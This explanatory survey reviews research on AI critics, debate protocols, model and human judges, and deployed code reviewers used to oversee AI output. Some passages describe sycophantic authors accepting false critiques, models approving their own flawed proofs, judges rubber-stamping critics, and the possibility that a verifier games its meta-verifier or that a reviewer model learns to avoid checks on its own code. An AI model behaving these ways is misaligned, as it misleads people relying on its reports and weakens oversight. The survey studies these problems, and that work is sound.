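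Models also describe tests that they haven't run. In one of the debates, a critic traced a correct program by hand, left out the step that lowers a counter, and claimed that the program printed −1 instead of 3. The author pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated the same trace. Running the program would have shown that it printed 3. A user should ask the critic for the input and expected output, then run the test themselves or have software run it.

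Checking a quotation against its source is quick and needs no expertise. Software can do it, as it did in the debates that Khan and colleagues ran in 2024. This check would have helped with one of the grid puzzles in Elasky and colleagues' study, where the critic worked out the right rule but misread the author's answer. The critic claimed that a row contained a 7 where it had a 6, and stood by this claim even after the author quoted the row again.

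An accurate quotation can still mislead. In another debate, a judge quoted a real line of code and wrote that it would overwrite the last item in a list whenever a certain value was −1, but the line above it prevented that. The judge rejected a correct program that both the author and the critic had endorsed.

### Asking the author "Is this right?"

Suppose the user copies the critic's six complaints back into the session that wrote the file program and asks, "Is this right?" The author replies that these are excellent points and rewrites the program. The author may simply be agreeing rather than giving a second opinion. It might have given the same reply to a false complaint, for example that the program never closes the files it opens. In Parmar and colleagues' data-cleaning experiment, the author models similarly removed sound steps because a critic had objected to them.

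A user can test whether the author's agreement is good evidence by adding a complaint they know is false. If the author accepts that one too, its acceptance of the other six is little evidence that they are true. The user can learn more by asking the author for something checkable, such as a request that would get past the path check and the reply the program should give.

A model can also err in its own favour when it checks its own work. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in one reply tended to call the proof correct, even when a separate checker easily found flaws. When a model is asked whether its own program is right, its answer may therefore depend more on how it is asked than on the program.

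An author's reply is useful when it contains a fact that someone else can confirm. In the debate about the counter, the author was right and named the exact step the critic had skipped, and anyone could have checked that step in the code.

### Judges that check and judges that repeat

In a debate, the judge has to decide whether the critique is true. Elasky and colleagues measured when debate helps by comparing it with open consultancy, which has no critic. They used five pairs of models, each with a stronger model as author and critic and a weaker one from the same developer as judge. Three pairs worked on 976 programming-contest problems and two on 120 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In the debates, the author wrote an answer and the critic said whether it agreed. After two rounds of speeches from both sides, the judge ruled on the answer.

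| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy, in points (95% interval) | Critic's objections that were right | Wrong answers the critic objected to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 85% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 97% | 78% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 92% | 49% |
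| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 83% | 47% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67% | 63% |

The last two columns follow from the study's counts of right and wrong verdicts. These critics' objections were right far more often than those of the critic in the opening example, partly because between 26% and 40% of the answers were wrong. If only 10% had been wrong and the Qwen3.5-122B critic had made errors at the same rates, 63% of its objections would have been right instead of 85%.

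The three pairs that gained did so mainly because the judges approved fewer wrong answers. With Gemini, for example, wrong approvals fell from 18.3% of all puzzles under consultancy to 8.3% under debate. Wrong rejections changed by less than three percentage points in all three pairs.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. One is that the critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge that sees only the answer. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better, so neither could help its judge much. Being better at checking answers than at producing them isn't enough, since this was true of the models in all five pairs, including these two.

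The other condition is that the judge must check the critique instead of simply trusting it. To measure this, the researchers had Claude Opus read transcripts and record whether the judge had done its own work, such as tracing the code or building a counterexample. The table shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had done such work.

| Debater and judge | Consultancy | Answer alone | Full debate | Answer and critic's opening |
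|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 94% | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 78% | 91% | 100% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 67% | 31% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 67% | 61% | 53% | 25% |

The gpt-oss judge checked much less after a critic had given its argument. In one debate, the program printed 4 for an input of zero, where the right answer was 1. The critic pointed to that input but wrongly predicted an output of 0. The judge drew up a table of test cases, wrongly stated that the program had a special rule for zero, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

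In one of the pairs that gained, the judge caught an error by checking the critic's argument. The task was to write a program that builds a tree, a branching diagram of connected points, with a given total size for its branches. The program accepted totals that no tree can have. When the judge saw only the answer, it went through the examples in the problem statement and approved the program. In the debate, the critic argued that the total for *n* points can't be below 2*n* − 1. The judge rederived this limit and tried a tree with three points, where the minimum is 5. It rejected the program after finding that it accepted a smaller total.

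Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Both conditions held in the three pairs that gained and both failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either condition alone would be enough. The pairs that gained also contained the most capable models, so general ability could explain part of the difference. For the pairs without a significant gain, the data rule out only improvements larger than about three to five points. Nobody checked Claude Opus's labels against a person's, though a constant bias in the labels wouldn't explain a fall from 82% to 31%.

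### One critique is nearly enough

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the three pairs that gained, the judge reached the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94% to 99% of cases. For the larger Qwen pair, dropping those speeches cut the cost per problem from 6 cents to about 2 cents. The study leaves open whether rebuttals are useful in training.

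Extra text by itself didn't help. When the researchers replaced the critic with a second consultant that wrote and defended another answer, the larger Qwen judge improved by 2.1 points, which wasn't statistically significant, and the smaller one got 5.6 points worse.

The gain from debate depended on how well the judge did without a critic. The programming judge's original prompt told it to distrust the author's defence and trace an example itself. After noticing that the larger Qwen pair's judge sometimes invented counterexamples to correct programs, the researchers tried a simpler prompt without these instructions. Consultancy improved by 8.2 points and debate by only 1.4, so the gain from debate fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. But the same change made the gpt-oss judge worse, partly because it produced more verdicts that software couldn't read.

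A stronger judge reduced the gain further. With Qwen3.5-122B as author, critic and judge, debate beat consultancy by 3.3 points under the original prompt and by 1.9 under the simpler one, though the 1.9-point difference could be due to chance. A critic should therefore help users less if they can already assess programs well. But users who can't assess programs at all may also be unable to check what the critic says.

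### Mathematics and a capability threshold

In June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal updated *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adding mathematics and rewriting their account of the results. In the updated version, debate beat consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and subject. They say that debate helps once the judge is above a capability threshold, which differs between subjects. The gpt-oss pair, for example, gained from debate in mathematics but not in programming.

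The choice of baseline makes a large difference to the results in mathematics. The table gives macro-F1 scores.

| Debater and judge | Consultancy | Answer alone | Full debate | Answer and critic's opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 53.5% | 64.1% | 69.0% | 70.9% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 68.2% | 75.0% | 74.6% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 54.1% | 62.5% | 57.5% | 62.5% |

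All three judges did better when they saw only the answer than when the author also argued for it. The gpt-oss judge scored 6.4 points higher with debate than with consultancy, but no higher than with the answer alone. For that judge, the critic seems to have undone the harm caused by the author's advocacy. That helps a user who would otherwise ask the author for reassurance, but not one who would just read the answer.

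The threshold is also hard to separate from the earlier explanation. It describes which pairs gained, and with eight combinations from a few model families, almost any measure of ability would fit. The judge always came from the same family as the critic, so the results may not apply to a judge and critic from different families.

The update also casts doubt on how much checking the judges did. The larger Qwen pair's judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. For gpt-oss the figures were 0.903 and 0.564. Some of the drop is expected, because critics tend to get harder questions wrong. Even so, Elasky and colleagues now think that much of the benefit comes from a good critic and that the judge is probably "just rubber stamping". This is compatible with the high rates of checking in the first version, because a judge can trace a program step by step and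 still reach the conclusion the critic suggested.

One commenter objected that macro-F1 may favour debate because it rewards judges that approve and reject in more equal numbers. Plain accuracy also rose in the five combinations that gained, though usually by less. The increase was about 11 points on the grid puzzles, 7.6 in programming, and in mathematics 2.5 for the larger Qwen pair and 5.0 for gpt-oss. The commenter also called the set-up a "scaffolded grader" instead of a debate, because the critic was free to agree with the author. Elasky and colleagues accept that the set-up isn't adversarial, so the results are less informative about the contest that Irving and colleagues proposed, but more relevant to a user who asks a second model for an opinion.

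Marking mathematics by the final answer can also reward a critic that skips the step a solution depends on, which is why the researchers left it out at first. In one trial debate, the author assumed without proof that a certain sequence gave the largest possible value. The critic accepted this and checked only the arithmetic, but its approval counted as a success because the final number was right.

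### Training a model to check the critic

*DeepSeekMath-V2* deals with this problem in written proofs, where a right final answer doesn't show that the argument is sound. Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek first trained a verifier, which plays the role of critic. It reads a proof, lists the faults, and gives a score *s*′ of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Mathematicians had scored the same proofs, and the verifier's reward was higher the closer it came to the expert's score *s*:

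reward = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

Like the first stage of *Critique-RL*, this rewards a correct verdict without checking the reasons given for it. Suppose step 7 of a proof is invalid, so the expert scores the proof 0. A verifier that also scores it 0, but because of a nonexistent error in step 3, still gets the full reward.

To address this, the researchers added another model, the meta-verifier, which reads the problem, the proof and the verifier's report. It assesses whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. Experts graded a set of reports on these points, and the researchers trained the meta-verifier to predict those grades. They then multiplied the verifier's original reward by the meta-verifier's grade. If the meta-verifier detects that the fault in step 3 is invented and grades the report 0, the verifier's reward is 0, even though its score for the proof was right.

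After this training, the average grade of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for proofs stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier gave those grades, and the verifier had been trained to get high grades from it. The grades could have risen because the verifier invented fewer faults, or because its reports became more convincing to the meta-verifier without becoming more accurate. Grades from independent experts before and after the training would have been better evidence.

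Shao and colleagues also used the two kinds of checking to label new proofs without people. Suppose the system produces eight reports on a proof, and three of them contain alleged faults. Two of these score the proof 0 and the third scores it 0.5. Five meta-checks then vote on each of the three. If the rules require two confirmed reports, and the votes confirm both that gave 0, the system labels the proof 0. If the votes reject all three reports, it labels the proof 1. If they confirm only one, it discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

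This method replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. The paper reports that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks, but gives no figure. As with panels of judges, voting can correct mistakes that vary from check to check, but not one the model makes every time, such as misunderstanding a theorem.

The division of labour makes sense because judging a named fault is easier than finding one. Someone who reads "step 7 divides by a number that could be zero" has to examine one step instead of the whole proof. But the votes only concern reports that claim a fault, so if all eight reports miss the invalid step, there is nothing to vote on and the proof gets full marks.

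Better evidence comes from the final proofs, which experts marked. The final model wrote many proofs for each competition problem, checked each one 64 times, and revised those in which it found faults. The experts judged that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of the 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. The proofs of the solved problems had passed all 64 checks. For the unsolved problems, the model usually identified real faults in its proofs. This suggests that its approvals were reliable on these problems, but there were at most a few dozen approvals, and the results don't show how often the model reported faults that weren't there.

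The proof-writing model also learned to assess its own proofs. Its reward weighted the quality of the proof at 0.76 and the honesty of the assessment at 0.24. A worthless proof receives up to 0.24 if the assessment rates it as worthless and identifies the flaws, and nothing if the assessment rates it as complete. This addresses the model's tendency to approve its own work, as long as the verifier that awards the points can recognise the flaws.

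### Code reviewers in daily use

Companies now use critics on a large scale to review code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe the reviewer that OpenAI runs on every pull request (a proposed change to a shared program). It can read the whole codebase and run code, unlike CriticGPT, which often invented bugs and which they say wasn't suitable for practical use. In October 2025 the reviewer was also checking more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company.

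OpenAI chose to miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because engineers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues judge a comment by its expected value:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a real bug would take 30 minutes to fix later, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 15. At the 31% precision of the opening example, checking a comment loses about 11 minutes on average, while at 67% it saves about 5. If the bug would take two days to fix, even the less precise critic is well worth using. For checks that run during training, OpenAI instead puts catching more mistakes ahead of avoiding false alarms, because nobody has to read them.

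Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a similar system, whose launch InfoQ reported in April 2026. Several agents look for bugs at the same time, and the system then checks their findings to remove false alarms before a person sees them. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average. After Anthropic adopted the system, the share of its pull requests with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%.

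| Reviewer | Measure | Result | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's | Incorrect comments on recent changes to open-source programs | Fewer than from GPT-5 when it saw only the changed lines | Human evaluators, in a test that OpenAI reported |
| OpenAI's | Comments that led the code's author to change it | 52.7% | OpenAI, from its own use |
| OpenAI's | Positive reactions among all reactions to comments | Over 80% | Users who chose to react |
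| Anthropic's | Findings marked as incorrect | Under 1% | Anthropic's engineers |

Only the first of these measures approximates a false alarm rate. An engineer may ignore a true comment because the bug doesn't matter, or change the code in response to a false one because that is easier than arguing. The remaining 47.3% of OpenAI's comments are therefore a mixture of false, trivial and neglected ones.

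Anthropic's figure is the lowest, but it counts only the findings that engineers marked as wrong. Suppose the tool reports 1,000 findings, and engineers examine 300 of them and mark 9 as wrong. The reported rate would be 0.9%, but the rate among examined findings would be 3%. Anthropic doesn't say how many findings engineers examined. In both cases the results were published by the company that built the tool, so neither is an independent measurement.

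OpenAI's reviewer and its code-writing model, Codex, are the same underlying model given different tasks. Engineers changed the code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written by Codex, compared with 53% of its comments on those written by people. Trębacz and colleagues infer from the similarity that the reviewer still works on the model's own code. The difference could mean that the reviewer is somewhat worse at checking Codex's code, or only that the two kinds of code contain different faults. In another test, which used bugs that people had already confirmed, the reviewer found fewer of the bugs in Codex's code, and its results on that code fell faster when it had less time to think. The researchers say they have no clean way to measure whether the model is learning to avoid its own checks.

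A low rate of false alarms can also lead people to trust a clean review too much. In the opening example, 2 of the 74 answers the critic passed were flawed. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a lack of comments as a guarantee. Anthropic leaves approval to a person.

### Production use and the people who read the reviews

In October 2026, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield wrote in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that there was no documented case of frontier laboratories using scalable oversight protocols in production. Yet in an earlier talk, Trębacz had called OpenAI's code reviewer "scalable oversight in practice".

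Whether these statements conflict depends on what counts as a protocol. If the term means debate and similar schemes, the companies' reports don't contradict Bodkin and colleagues, because the deployed tools have no judge that hears both sides and no opposed rewards, and the companies haven't claimed any of the guarantees that theorists have proved for debate. But both companies have documented using critics to help people supervise code they can't fully evaluate alone, so if any such critic counts as a protocol, Bodkin and colleagues' statement is too broad.

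Both tools rely on a person to decide which findings are true, and that check may be getting less reliable. Bodkin and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. They also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who says he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore", and a colleague who says staff have no choice but to ask another copy of the model to read the first one's output. These two quotes are individual remarks, not survey results. An engineer who works this way can't easily tell a false finding from a true one, and might accept a false one or pass it back to the author with the question "Is this right?"

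Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors ask the people responsible for a piece of work to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, the company would pause any release that depended on the work until they could. If a quarter of projects would fail such an audit, auditing 17 chosen at random would give a 99% chance of finding at least one that fails. The audit would show whether the engineers understood the program well enough to assess a reviewer's complaint, but they would still need to test whether the complaint was true.

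## Choosing the judge: debate trials with people and with models

When nobody can test a complaint, a judge has to decide whether to believe it. The judge may be the user, another person or another model, and researchers have measured how often each gives the right verdict after reading a debate. In the trials described here, researchers told people or existing models to argue, without training them on the judge's verdicts, and then compared those verdicts with an answer key.

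### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

Most early trials used QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories. They let the debaters read the story but deliberately kept it from the judge. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people debate the answers in one or two turns, but the debates didn't significantly improve the human judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with strong human debaters, but debate stopped helping when GPT-4 took their place.

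In 2024, Khan and colleagues had models debate and used both models and people as judges. The debaters could quote short passages from the hidden story, and software confirmed that each quotation was genuine. Judges were right more often after a debate than after a consultancy or with no help. On a few tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate did no better than asking the judge directly, though in those tests the judge was the same model as the debaters.

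*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) examined this difference more closely, using nine tasks with 128 questions each. Each question paired the right answer with a random wrong one. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides for three rounds. The judges were the same model and three older or smaller ones: Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B.

| Tasks | What the judge could see besides the arguments | Debate compared with consultancy | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
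|---|---|---|---|
| Three reading tasks | The question, but not the article | Better | Better than without the article, no better than with it |
| Five tasks in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge | Everything the debaters saw | Better | Mixed, with little or no advantage |
| One task with images | Everything the debaters saw | Better | Mixed |

Extra rounds and worked examples for the judge made little difference.

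Debate can help a judge who can't see the story, even one who is poor at weighing arguments. If the question is whether a character left town, and one debater quotes the line in which she boards a train, the judge learns something new and can answer. A judge who could read the story would have found that line without a debate. The user of the file program, by contrast, can see all 200 lines but doesn't understand them.

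### A consultant who must defend the wrong answer

Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, but the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Suppose a judge accepts the consultant's answer 80% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. Because half the assigned answers are wrong, that judge is right 50% of the time. If debate raises this to 65%, the gain is 15 points.

If the consultant is instead an author defending its own answers, 80% of which are right, the same judge accepts 64 of the 80 right answers and rejects 4 of the 20 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 68%. Debate's accuracy is still 65%, so it is now slightly less accurate than consultancy. But the judge rejects 13 of the 20 wrong answers with debate, compared with 4 with consultancy.

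Kenton and colleagues also compared consultancy and debate when the model could choose which answer to defend. In open consultancy, judges were equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or a wrong one. In open debate, where an opponent argued for the other answer, judges did a little worse than in open consultancy when the first model had chosen correctly and much better when it hadn't.

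In a debate, an opponent can supply evidence that a consultant leaves out. Zhang and colleagues note that many of the judges' errors in the 2023 trial with human consultants happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

Assigning sides may also make wrong answers easier to detect than they would be in ordinary use. A typical prompt, from *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), instructs the consultant to argue its stance until the end. If models argue more persuasively for what they believe, as that paper's title states, then a model told to defend a wrong answer will make a weaker case than one that believes it, and a judge who rejects the weaker case might accept the stronger one.

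### People judging unfamiliar facts

Carro and colleagues ran their 2026 trial without a hidden text. They chose ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about, such as controlled nuclear fusion, and wrote ten pairs of claims about each. In one pair, the true claim was that the Joint European Torus, a fusion machine, had produced a record 59 megajoules of sustained fusion energy, and the false claim was that it had never sustained fusion. No outside expert checked the claims.

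Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, one defending the true claim and the other the false one. In each of three rounds, both debaters wrote a statement of up to 100 words without seeing the other's statement for that round. The judges were people with no expertise in the subject, recruited online. Each judge chose a claim and rated their confidence, read one debate, and then chose again.

The researchers also balanced what the judges believed beforehand. In each condition, about half believed something true about the topic in general, such as that controlled fusion exists, and about half believed the opposite. If nearly everyone had started with the right belief, a debate that changed nobody's mind would have looked like a success. Balanced groups let the researchers count both the people a debate corrected and the people it misled.

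| Condition | Right before | Right after reading | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Debate, then a question on a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The 507 participants were spread over these five conditions. The percentages for ordinary debate are consistent with 38 right answers out of 92 before reading and 53 afterwards. That gain was statistically significant (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). The change after consultancy was not significant, but consultancy did make people more confident.

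The size of the gain is uncertain. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so guessing again after reading would on average have raised its score to 50%. A final score of 57.6% from 92 people isn't clearly better than guessing. The consultancy group finished about nine points lower, but with groups this small, that difference could also be due to chance.

The related-claim condition tested whether people had learned something general from the debate. For example, a person might read a debate about American policy on supersonic flight and then answer a question about an accident involving a supersonic aircraft. Accuracy was nearly the same as in the ordinary condition, which Carro and colleagues take as a sign that the benefit carried over. But accuracy on related claims could plausibly be anywhere from 13 points lower to 15 points higher.

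Confidence after the debate was more informative. Across ordinary debates and debates followed by discussion among people, 61.3% of verdicts were right. When people gave a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, 74% of their verdicts were right. Raising the threshold to 85 left only 27.6% of the verdicts and increased accuracy only to 75%.

Using one model for both debaters keeps them equal in general ability, but it doesn't test whether a critic would find the author's mistake. The researchers always assigned one debater to argue for the true claim, but if an author and critic with the same weights share a misconception, neither will argue for it. Two copies of a model trained to be truthful might also drift towards the same position, so the researchers required each debater to keep its arguments consistent with a general stance, such as that controlled fusion does or doesn't exist.

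### Models judging the same debates

Researchers often use models as judges because they are cheaper and faster than people. Carro and colleagues had eight models judge their debates, first without telling them what to believe, and then with a prompt that assigned each judge a true or false general belief about the topic. The table shows the five commercial models and the small open-weight model that lost the most.

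| Judge | No assigned belief: before → after debate | Assigned belief: before → after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% → 47.5% | |

Without an assigned belief, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Gemma, with 4 billion parameters, fell to about chance accuracy. The other two open-weight models also did worse after the debates, though not significantly. Claude Sonnet 4 lost about as much accuracy after consultancy as after debate, so adding an opposing debater didn't reduce the loss.

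With assigned beliefs, the averages start near 50% because half of the judges had a false belief. The averages don't show how much the judges differed. When given a false belief, Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% to 8.1% accuracy after the debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

These figures may reflect how the judge followed instructions more than what it believed. The prompt told the judge to answer from the assigned perspective, but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that held on to a false claim may have prioritized the first instruction. It wouldn't necessarily hold on as firmly to a mistake it had learned in training.

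### Juries

To test juries, Carro and colleagues grouped the human verdicts from the debate and discussion conditions into panels and calculated what each panel would have decided by voting. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised the post-debate figure to 65.3%. Under this weighting, one vote for fusion at a confidence of 90 would outweigh two votes against it at 40 and 30.

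The increase of almost 20 points overstates the benefit of voting. Individual verdicts in the same data were already right 61.3% of the time after the debates, so majority voting added about one point and weighting about four. Discussion brought no reliable improvement; groups of two to four people who talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator were about as accurate afterward as before.

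The experiments with model juries used panels of three or seven judges with assigned beliefs. The majority held the true belief in half of the panels and the false one in the other half. If the judges voted as their prompts suggested, the panels would be right about half the time, so it's not surprising that three copies of Sonnet 4 scored 53.8% by majority vote after the debates. We can learn little from this design about juries of models without assigned beliefs.

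It does show how discussion can make verdicts less accurate. When three copies of Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. The loss came from panels where the majority had the true belief, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Judges in the minority changed their answers 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for judges in the majority. When consensus wasn't required, a lone judge with the true belief gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the false belief adopted it 17.7% of the time.

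Panels that mixed different models did better. The accuracy of seven judges drawn from five models rose from 58.3% to 64.3% during discussion, while that of seven copies of Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. But the mixed judges also had different demographic personas in their prompts, so the benefit may not have come from mixing models. Increasing a panel from three to seven judges made no significant difference to final accuracy under any of the rules.

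### Looking for the point at issue

A debater with a fixed side has no reason to admit a mistake. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, removed the fixed sides. Their procedure, based on human mediation, starts with two strong models that have given different answers to a question:

1. Each model reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, meaning the premise, step or smaller question on which they disagree.
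2. Each revises its confidence in the two answers, then keeps its own answer or adopts the other's.
3. Each writes a new argument.
4. The exchange ends when the models agree or reach a limit on the number of turns, and a weaker judge gives the verdict.

On three sets of expert-level questions (GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam), judges were right 62.1% of the time with this procedure and 49.2% with standard debate. In some conditions the gain reached 27.5 points.

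Much of the improvement may come from the strong models settling the question before the judge has to. If the judge accepts whatever the models agree on, its accuracy is roughly

share of disputes that end in agreement on the right answer + (share left unresolved × the judge's accuracy on those)

Suppose the judge would get 50 of 100 disputes right after a standard debate. In disagreement resolution, the models agree on the right answer in 45, agree on a wrong one in 25, and leave 30 unresolved. If the judge gets half of those 30 right, the total is 60. If the models instead agreed on the right answer in 25 and a wrong one in 45, the total would be 40. Assuming the judge does as well on the unresolved disputes as after a standard debate, the procedure beats debate only if the models' agreements are right more often than the judge would be on the same disputes.

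Jiang and colleagues prove a similar result for judges that are weak enough, provided the models' confidence matches how often they are right. They also assume that the models follow instructions and reason reliably, and they acknowledge that a dishonest model could defeat either procedure.

The trial also included only questions on which the models disagreed and at least one was right. In ordinary use, if the author and critic made the same mistake, there would be no disagreement to resolve.

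### People who have already seen the answer

Someone judging a model's work usually knows which answer the model prefers. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied how this knowledge affects human judges. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports an existing belief, in this case that the model is probably right.

Recchia and colleagues first re-examined the 2022 trial by Bowman and colleagues, in which people chatting with a model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On factual questions, people averaged 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly, and they did best when they sent none. Recchia's team suspects that many people answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model.

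That strategy can beat both partners even if nobody checks any answers. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions, and the model is right on 70% of any group of questions. If the model answers the other 60, the pair gets 40 + 42 = 82 right, compared with 70 for the model alone. As models improve, the person adds less. The message counts fit this explanation but don't prove it, since people may also send more messages about harder questions.

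In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered difficult two-option questions while chatting with GPT-3.5. Half of them also saw one argument for each option, which the researchers call a one-turn debate. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time, and people who also saw the two arguments were right 73% of the time. The arguments may have narrowed the gap, but they didn't make people more accurate than the model.

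The main experiment gave people more time and outside sources. It recruited 106 British freelancers to answer 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, they estimated how likely each option was to be correct, read GPT-4's answer, revised their estimates, then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI. The instructions said that GPT-4 was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of the participants also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to investigate.

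GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. People's final accuracy was 74% without its suggestions and 73% with them, so they would have done as well by accepting all of GPT-4's answers. Experts later judged that only 39% of the suggestions about GPT-4's wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

After researching online, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Several wrote that they had trusted the answer because they had found nothing to contradict it. This can be reasonable. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and research exposes 10 of the 25 wrong ones without casting doubt on any of the right ones. Then 83% of the remaining answers are right, so someone who finds no contradiction should be more confident than before, including in the 15 cases where the answer is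 wrong. A clearer sign that the checking failed is that participants ended up no more accurate than the model.

Recchia and colleagues conclude that trials should use open consultancy as a baseline. They knew of no published trial with human judges and a frontier model as the consultant in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy. They didn't test longer debates. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (2026), by Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues including Recchia, is about free-form debate.

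### Why the trials disagree

Debate helps more on some tasks than others, and the best explanation is whether information is hidden from the judge. In the 2024 trials by Kenton and colleagues, the debaters and rules stayed the same across tasks, and judges did consistently better with debate than unaided only when there was an article they couldn't read. But hiding the text isn't enough by itself, because it was also hidden in Parrish and colleagues' short debates, which didn't help the judges.

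Carro and colleagues hid no text from their human judges, yet the judges improved. Those judges knew little about the topics, while Claude Opus 4.5 had probably learned a lot about them in training. The model judges had probably learned the same facts, so they got little new information from the debates. Debate therefore seems to help when it gives judges facts they lack, wherever those facts come from. Missing facts can't explain every improvement, though, because some of Elasky and colleagues' judges improved on programs they could read in full.

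The gap in ability between debater and judge also matters, but the pattern is less clear. Engels found that more capable judges did better in debates about TruthfulQA, a set of questions that test for common misconceptions. Kenton and colleagues found little benefit, and sometimes harm, when the judge was either much weaker than the debaters or the same model. This suggests that debate works best with a moderate gap. Gemma's collapse fits this, and Sonnet 4's losses might too, if it was too close in ability to Opus 4.5.

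But people presumably had the largest gap, and they improved. Carro and colleagues offer this explanation only tentatively, because they didn't vary the gap separately from everything else. It is also too flexible for their results to test, since almost any judge that fails to improve could be called too weak or too strong.

Prior belief might explain why judges respond differently to the same debate. Carro and colleagues deliberately chose topics on which people would have weak opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used COVID-19 and climate change, where opinions are likely to be stronger. Both studies divided judges by prior belief, and the human judges in the second study gained less from debate. This could be because strong beliefs are harder to change, but Carro and colleagues' judges also started with lower accuracy and so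 had more room to improve.

The two trials also differed in other ways. Rahman and colleagues gave the models reference sources and told them that the judge had limited access to evidence, so their judges were also missing information. Prior belief can't explain the results on the nine tasks either, because the same judges benefited consistently only on the reading tasks.

### A person or a model as judge

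People improved more than most models did, but they were still less accurate judges than the five commercial models. On Carro and colleagues' questions, people were right 57.6% of the time after a debate, while those models were right 85% to 93% of the time before reading anything. Someone who wants to know whether controlled fusion exists is therefore more likely to get the right answer by asking one of those models than by judging a debate.

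A human judge makes more sense when the model judge may share the author's mistake, or when the verdict depends on what people want from the work. The person needs a way to check the arguments. Without one, they may do no better than Recchia and colleagues' participants, who spent an extra 20 minutes researching each answer without becoming more accurate.

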